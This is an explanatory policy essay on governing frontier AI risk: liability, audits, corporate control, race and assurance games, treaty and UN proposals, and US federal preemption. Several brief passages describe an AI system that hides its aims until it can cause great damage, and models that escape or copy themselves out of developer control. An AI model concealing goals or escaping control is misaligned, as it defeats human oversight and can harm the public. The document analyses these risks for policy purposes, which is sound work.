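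Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil accepts this and suggests that courts base the award on how much the steps that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Weil also concedes that the scheme would not work well if developers expected few warning accidents. An AI system that concealed its aims until it could do great damage would cause no earlier accidents that could lead to lawsuits.

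### Audits and government contracts

Legislators can also reward precautions directly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers that volunteer. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would appeal only to developers that fear such lawsuits, so this approach too depends on liability. A stricter version would make an audit a condition of doing business, as a bill before the US House of Representatives would for the largest developers.

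Weil objects to both because the developer would usually choose and pay its own auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities shopped around for a lenient credit-rating agency, and competition between the agencies lowered standards. A legal shield also gives the developer a reason to do whatever earns the shield and nothing more. Weil prefers the early example of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. However, Weil admits that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when it judges the most extreme risks, since it could not pay those claims anyway.

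Governments can encourage precautions by buying only from developers that take them. The company that refused the $1 billion precaution would have saved $0.25 billion by taking it, so government contracts would change its decision if their expected profit exceeded the remaining $0.75 billion. The company's limited assets don't weaken this incentive, because it earns the profit whether or not an accident happens. However, officials have to write the required safeguards into the contract, so they need to know which safeguards work.

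### Who controls the company

Besides liability and contracts, which change what a company earns, its legal structure can change how much its directors care about earnings. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. This status protects directors from investor lawsuits when they put AI safety ahead of shareholder value, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). It does not require them to give up any particular amount of profit.

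Anthropic has also limited its shareholders' power to replace those directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses four of the seven, as Bilanz reports in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The company's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which lets them elect the other three, so people who buy shares on the stock market have little say in who sits on the board. For one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can refuse to approve the trust's nomination, or a removal without alleged misconduct, and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

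Anthropic's investors cannot simply vote in a new board if they want to release a model that the directors consider unsafe. This matters because the company will ask shareholders for patience while it loses billions, as The Irish Times reports in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). But Anthropic still faces pressure to sell its models against competitors and raise money for computing power. Outsiders also cannot check all of the trust's rules because the trust agreement is not public, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

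At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company. It kept this power in the 2025 restructuring and also received about a quarter of the shares, so it benefits when the company's value rises. Events in November 2023 suggest that such control can be fragile. The nonprofit's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and did so, but it could not run the company without its staff. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

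### Setting a price without choosing the method

Financial incentives are attractive under deep uncertainty mainly because legislators can set a price for harm without knowing which safeguards work. A developer that expects to pay for accidents can drop a useless test, try a new monitoring method or delay a release, whichever reduces the expected harm most cheaply. Weil argues that regulators, who know less about the technology than developers do, will make some rules too strict and others too lax, and that both mistakes are worse than leaving the choice to the company.

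The expected cost of liability also rises with the risk of harm. A legislator who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible should expect strict liability for catastrophes to cost developers almost nothing, while one who thinks it likely should expect a strong deterrent. Both can vote for the same law without settling their disagreement. The argument for disclosure is similar, but liability can change a developer's behaviour even if the government never acts on what it learns.

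Some of the remedies lose part of this advantage. Insurers have to estimate the risk before they set a premium, and a court that awards damages for a near miss has to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, after a particular system has failed in a particular way. The jury will therefore know more, though the failure of one system may reveal little about the next. And where the harm is far larger than any company's assets, the price the developer faces is too low.

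### Courts act after the harm

Compensation cannot help people who have died, and no court can reverse a catastrophe. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private certification, adds that only after someone is hurt do judges and juries without technical training decide what counted as reasonable care. They might have to judge decisions made many years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely.

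Weil answers that the expectation of a lawsuit influences a company long before any judgment. A legislature can strengthen that expectation by stating the liability rules in advance, and an insurance requirement makes the developer pay for risk as soon as it releases a model. This is a good answer for harms that a developer foresees and could afford. It is weaker for a developer that underestimates the danger or expects to become rich and powerful before a court can hold it liable. Compulsory insurance would help with overconfidence because a more cautious insurer would also have to approve the risk, but only up to the policy's coverage limit.

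### Liability can discourage the search for danger

The second objection could also weaken the case for disclosure. Lawyers already warn companies against putting dangers in writing. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits also gives developers a reason not to test for dangers, and not to investigate further when they find one. Companies in other industries face the same temptation, but society relies unusually heavily on AI developers to discover the risks.

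Strict liability removes only part of the problem. The victim no longer has to prove carelessness, but evidence that the company knew of the danger can still lead to punitive damages. The victim also still has to show that the company's model caused the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it. If it lets anyone download the model, victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. Releasing a model for download can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk, even though it is the more dangerous form of release. Under negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a court might find the release itself careless.

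Lawsuits can also make evidence public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Whatever the court decides, the dispute over the company's internal testing is now on the public record. But such a lawsuit can start only after someone has been hurt, and it can't uncover anything the company didn't write down.

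To counter the incentive to stay ignorant, Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that harms someone should pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. Directors who had failed to hire such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these penalties would be enough, and would have the law require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs, with independent experts checking that they do. In September 2024 Ramakrishnan had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but by 2026 Ramakrishnan thought that they were appearing.

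## The case for international agreement

A national legislature can require disclosure and make developers pay for harm, but only within the reach of its own courts, and the harm may spread further. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite genetic evidence suggesting that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 came from a research laboratory. People who caught it in other countries had no say in how that laboratory worked. A dangerous AI model can cross borders as easily, and a court in the victim's country may have no power over the developer.

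A state that restrains its own developers also has to consider its rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses by people who want a worldwide halt. National rules can still affect foreign companies, which must obey American law to serve American customers. But a government that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason not to slow down at all. Whether diplomacy can remove that reason depends on what each government would do if it could count on the other's restraint.

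### Two games

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose between developing AI carefully and hurrying. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain a point by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Promises don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

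The second table is an assurance game. Only the payoff for hurrying alone has changed, from 4 to 2, perhaps because the government now thinks that a rushed AI system could escape control and harm its own people too:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hurries** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now prefers to be careful if the other is careful, and to hurry if the other hurries. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* to A and hurrying is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. A should therefore be careful if *p* is more than one half.

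In an assurance game, diplomats mainly have to build confidence. Hotlines, joint statements and inspections may be enough, because neither state wants to cheat if the other keeps the agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, diplomats have to change the payoffs. A penalty of two points for hurrying while the other state is careful would turn the first table into the second. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also changed the payoffs by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) explain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*.

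Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger from AI would want to stop, so the second table would apply to them. The first table applies to a government that thinks the danger is small and the prize large. Under deep uncertainty, each government also has to guess how the other sees the danger. Suppose the second table applies to A, but A thinks there is a 60% chance that the first applies to B, in which case B would certainly hurry. A then sees at most a 40% chance that B will be cautious, so A hurries too, even though it would have preferred an agreement.

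### A race in five steps

Real competitors can cut safety by a little or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of that choice, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
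3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

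A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. A rival with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.5. The weaker and more reckless team wins, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

In the model's equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equally placed teams, it loses *ε*/*n* as a result. The gain equals the loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or the teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance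 of disaster is again 50%.

Much of this is intuitive. More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Their result about information is less intuitive. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

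| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the large risks, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong team takes safety risks if the runner-up is close behind. As *μ* grows, both close races and races among only weak teams become rarer, but close races do so more slowly, so public knowledge usually ends up more dangerous than private knowledge. The exception in the table is the row with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1.

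This result complicates the case for combining transparency with international restraint. A law that made developers publish the capabilities of their unreleased models could reveal that two of them were almost equally advanced, and both might then rush. But the result is about capabilities, whereas a published safety framework or incident report shows how careful a developer is, which is the evidence that players in an assurance game need. The model also leaves out negotiations, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust that rivals need to reach an agreement.

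### When small leads decide the race

In the 2013 model the best performer always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model two states race, and each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)], where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 in performance wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 20.

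Risk generally rises with *m*, because cutting corners then does more to improve the chance of winning. Publishing capabilities can lower or raise the risk. Rivals may discover that they are far apart, so both can be more careful, or that they are close, so both cut corners. In an example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The warning from the 2013 model therefore applies mainly when *m* is high and small leads decide the race.

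Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with history. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable public missile counts might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that a rival was slightly ahead in space, and the government sped up its own satellite program. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it. The missile race was also partly a contest to build more of an existing weapon, which the paper elsewhere treats as a different kind of race.

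Another of their results matters for AI because more than one developer could cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are as risky as the winner's, each state benefits less from its own caution and so takes less care. With full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, states that were already cutting corners halve their safety level. An agreement that bound only the leader would not solve this problem.

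Nobody has measured *m* for AI. It would be high if automated research let a small lead grow quickly, and lower if competitors could copy each other within months. Governments act on what they believe about *m*, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous. Their example in 2023 was excitement about language models bringing human-level AI soon, which looks less unreasonable now. They favour disclosure for new technologies, together with offers that persuade a state far behind to drop out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

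### A disaster with an unknown tipping point

In the race models, every competitor knows exactly how much risk it adds by cutting corners. Governments do not know this about AI, and they cannot say at what point further progress would become catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg ran experiments on how groups behave in that position. They were interested in climate change, but the players did not know this.

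In the 2012 experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the disaster, eight of ten groups avoided it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had bought their chips. Sixteen of these groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of disaster, and it struck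 all of them. The groups that knew the threshold bought about 150 chips on average, and those that did not bought fewer than 80.

The incentives explain the difference. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else buys 15, a student who buys none saves €6 but loses €0.75 in chip payments and €15 in the disaster, so it pays to contribute. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. The student who buys it gains at most €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. Not knowing the threshold therefore turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, in which every student wants the group to buy more chips but would rather someone else paid for them.

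The same arithmetic gives a dividing line. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, an expensive chip is worth buying when 15/*R* + 0.05 is at least 1, which means when *R* is no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and 100 students for each:

| Possible threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
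|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six unsuccessful groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escape. The figures in the first and last rows are the same as in 2012, so the new evidence seems to come from the three rows between them. Still, it is striking that narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save a single group. A government deciding alone usually benefits from somewhat better information about a danger, but governments that have to act together may benefit little until the information is very good.

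In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies these experiments to AI and argues that precaution will fall short as long as people disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond. Mengesha also argues that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing the threshold destroys cooperation, but the 2012 experiment contradicts this. However, even the smallest possible loss in that experiment, €10, was more than a student could save by not contributing. With AI, people disagree about whether the loss would be trivial or total, so this more encouraging result may not apply.

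The AI problem is harder than the game in other ways. The students knew that a threshold existed and what range it lay in, and no student could gain an advantage over the others by letting the group fail. They could also make up for a member who gave too little, whereas one careless AI developer might cause a disaster. But the United States and China deal with each other constantly and have many ways to reward or penalise each other, while the students were ten strangers who played for real only once and could not punish anyone. People also cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

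The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI agreement would fail, but they are a good reason not to rely on fear of catastrophe to sustain one. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that create their own incentives for countries to cooperate. Besides trade restrictions, they suggest technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them, like those that reduced oil releases from tankers.

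### Limits that governments set themselves

If nobody can locate the dangerous threshold, governments can choose a limit of their own and penalise anyone who crosses it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, propose a treaty of this kind. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental work, until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The limits apply to training computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

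| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Developers could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to existing models. These limits are severe. The ban starts at a tenth of the computation at which Anthropic's proposed framework would apply, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have broken it. Scher and colleagues call the numbers guesses and deliberately set them low, because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

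The treaty would also give each country 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and, running at full speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24.

Better training methods would gradually undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 four years later. They therefore want to restrict research into such methods as well, though they think restricting research is normally a bad idea.

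An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would oversee training and track chips. In an emergency, its director could change the computation limits for 30 days, after which either country could veto the change. Members would pressure violators and non-members through export controls and sanctions, and the draft does not rule out force.

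There is not yet the political will for any of this, as Scher and colleagues accept, so they sketch a path in five stages:

1. The two countries make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure communication channels, confidentially exchange information about their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance.
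3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking compliance.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time gained to work on making superintelligence safe.

The order of the second and third stages is a weak point. The two governments would learn about each other's capabilities before any limits took effect, and if they found they were nearly level in a decisive race, both might speed up, according to the models. The exchange may still be worth the risk, since governments are unlikely to agree to limits with a rival they know nothing about. Announcing training runs in advance also helps in an assurance game, because each announcement that proves accurate gives the other side a little more reason to trust the next one.

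Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty, even if it worked, would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could abuse, though its drafters think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

### Two powers or the whole United Nations

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a similar complaint about national rules but proposes a very different institution. The conference's expert group, led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, wants a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. Most international commitments on AI are still voluntary, but under this proposal countries would gradually take on binding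 duties through conventions.

Most of the design comes from existing bodies:

| Existing body | What it does | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assesses the science for governments | Regular reviews of AI progress and risk |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Verifies compliance and rates nuclear incidents on a common scale | Compliance reviews and shared risk categories |
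| World Health Organization | Requires countries to report outbreaks | Cross-border warnings and emergency response |
| World Trade Organization | Settles disputes under agreed rules | Arbitration between governments, companies and others |

In an extreme emergency, countries could jointly suspend risky experiments or halt the use of a model under the plan. The plan also includes money, training and shared technology for developing countries, which would give them a reason to join that a simple ban would not. But it sets no limit on computation and does not specify who could order a particular developer to stop.

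The two proposals also differ on export controls. Scher and colleagues would use them to keep chips away from countries outside the treaty, while the World Internet Conference report counts them among the measures that divide countries and destroy trust. This disagreement reflects a trade-off, because two governments can agree on terms faster than nearly 200 can, but other countries have less reason to accept terms they did not help to write. Successful precedents do not settle the matter either. Scher and colleagues say the precedents for their own treaty show that similar mechanisms are feasible, but do not show that they would work for AI.

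### Agreeing in advance what to do in a crisis

Mengesha's proposal does not require a treaty or agreement about how likely a disaster is. Each developer writes its own safety policy, and these policies concentrate on preventing harm. If prevention failed, companies, cloud providers and governments might first discuss a joint response during the emergency. A well-coordinated response benefits everyone, but whoever prepares for it bears the cost, so nobody prepares enough.

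Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of possible crises. One might be a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and run drills. Nuclear safety and disease control already have similar agreed-upon procedures for warning others and coordinating a response.

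A registry fits the race models better than a general exchange of capability data. It would let rivals see how others intend to respond to danger without revealing who is ahead. It could also reassure governments that see themselves in an assurance game, if authorities in different countries shared their plans.

The plans would have to be believable, though. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a conditional commitment, but Mengesha points out that it works in the wrong direction, because the company may lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them. In the 2012 experiment, when the threshold was uncertain, most students contributed less than they had pledged, because they had used their pledges to encourage others to give. Mengesha proposes making participants post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions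 were met. A national authority could collect such a bond from a company, but no authority has the power to collect one from the United States or China.

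## The case for light rules, adaptation and resilience

Disclosure duties, compulsory insurance and treaties all require governments to build something new before they know how large the danger is. Two groups think this is a mistake, for different reasons. The Trump administration and several market-oriented think tanks want few rules because they expect rules to slow American companies down. A group of academics expects AI to change society more slowly than its developers predict, and would focus on making hospitals, power grids and other institutions harder to damage. The academics also oppose heavy restrictions on AI companies, but they support disclosure and audits, which the administration distrusts.

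### Few rules and a national lead

President Trump argued in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that the United States is in an AI race with adversaries and that American companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation". He objected that state laws create fifty different sets of rules, push ideological bias into models and reach beyond the states' borders. He called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard instead.

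In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in nonbinding recommendations, to write that standard. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that earlier White House documents on AI had set out strategy, whereas this one called for specific laws. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the White House also warned against vague standards and open-ended liability. That warning is hard to reconcile with proposals to make developers pay for every accident.

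Trump has since softened his tone more than his policy. In early November 2026, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

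One argument for this position is that early rules lock in mistakes. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Like the limits in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, this threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says the computation needed to reach a given level of performance usually halves every 16 months. At that rate, the law will eventually miss powerful new models while still covering weaker old ones. A state agency recommends updates every year, but the legislature has to pass them.

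Reason Foundation nevertheless prefers SB 53 to the bill Newsom vetoed, because reporting duties leave developers free to experiment and give the state information for better rules later. States can also correct their own laws. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the December order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and five months later, before the law took effect, Colorado had replaced it with a notice requirement.

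Supporters of light rules also argue that existing law covers most of the harm AI does. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has ruled out AI-specific rules, so financial firms must deal with AI failures under existing rules on keeping services running. This works for banks because a regulator already supervises them. No comparable body supervises frontier developers in the United States, and without a law such as SB 53, a developer that ignores its own safety policy may not have broken any rule.

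The complaint about fifty state regimes has some basis. In 2025, Reason Foundation compared three definitions of a covered developer. California's used computation and revenue, New York's bill added training cost, and a Michigan bill did not use computation. If five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, a company would need lawyers to work out which laws applied to it. But the frontier laws that states have actually passed resemble one another, and they mostly affect a few very large companies, not the start-ups that the order mentions.

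The argument for light rules that politicians use most readily is competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, said that America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China", in a statement in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A ban on training larger models could end the United States' lead within months, whereas publishing a safety framework takes a few employees some time. The measured costs of such rules, which a later section examines, matter more here than the general fear of delay.

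### How Washington can override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts a state law that conflicts with it. An executive order can't do this alone, so Trump used other means in December 2025:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and the states that passed them would lose some federal broadband money.
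- Federal agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, though his administration is open to a federal disclosure rule. It promised not to seek to preempt state laws on child safety or on state governments' use of AI.

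The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since the order and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order did not deter many state legislatures. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

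Congress has the clearer power to preempt state AI laws, but it had already refused twice. Tech Times reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, in a defence bill, also failed.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that offered the states' defenders something in return. States could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, and the largest developers would have federal duties instead. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes the main ones:

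| Developer's annual revenue | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Over $50 million | Publish transparency reports | |
| Over $50 million | Report critical safety incidents to CAISI | Within 15 days, plus a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Over $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Within a year of the law's passage, with yearly updates |
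| Over $500 million | Hire an auditor licensed by CAISI | At least two audits a year |

The duties would apply only to companies that train frontier models. Their frameworks would have to address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The auditors would judge both whether a framework was good enough and whether the company followed it, which is more than OpenAI's plan requires.

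The draft defines development as everything a developer does with a model before deployment. States could therefore still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would survive. But the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as well as the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three safety laws, but Roll Call found no difference in the text between federalizing and preempting them.

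DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's disclosure and audit duties borrow heavily from the California and New York laws and from an Illinois bill that was still awaiting the governor's signature. Of the three, only the Illinois bill required audits. The draft would therefore have overridden state laws where they were most alike and left in place those on chatbots and other uses, which may vary much more. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft would not have covered most businesses that only use AI.

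Opposition came from several directions within hours. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. He also said the draft would stop states from addressing new harms from AI. That is an exaggeration, because states could still act on harms from the use of AI, but they could not require a test before a model's release, when many of the precautions against catastrophe have to be taken.

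Labor unions and consumer groups rejected the draft too, and a House Democratic commission on AI said that it "does not meet the enormity" of the issue. Some companies objected for the opposite reason, and the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on developers, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Supporters included Steidler (2026), whose *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* called it arguably the most important step Congress had taken on AI. But the compromise included what each side disliked most, and ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers did not expect it to pass.

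The timing was another weakness. The disclosure and audit duties would expire three years after the law passed, but developers would have up to a year to publish their first frameworks. If preemption began immediately, state requirements could end a year before the federal frameworks existed, and those frameworks might then be required for only two years.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the audits and transparency reports reappeared in a separate bill in July. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep varying after the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

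### Institutions as the bottleneck

The academic critics instead start from a disagreement about how AI changes the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. Researchers have to invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and people and organisations have to adopt the products and change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

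Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. (Rishi Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California Report.) They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. People who expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon tend to ignore this delay. Sceptics tend to point it out without asking, as Kapoor and colleagues would, whether the trials could safely become faster.

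Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers who promise a century of progress in a few years and critics who want to stop that progress make the same mistake of assuming that a model's capability decides the outcome. Naam's finding that AI handles far shorter tasks in daily work than on benchmarks fits their view, though a company that automated its own research would have fewer outside institutions to wait for.

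Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, because a criminal can use a new tool immediately, while a hospital may need years to reorganise around it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

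### Resilience or nonproliferation

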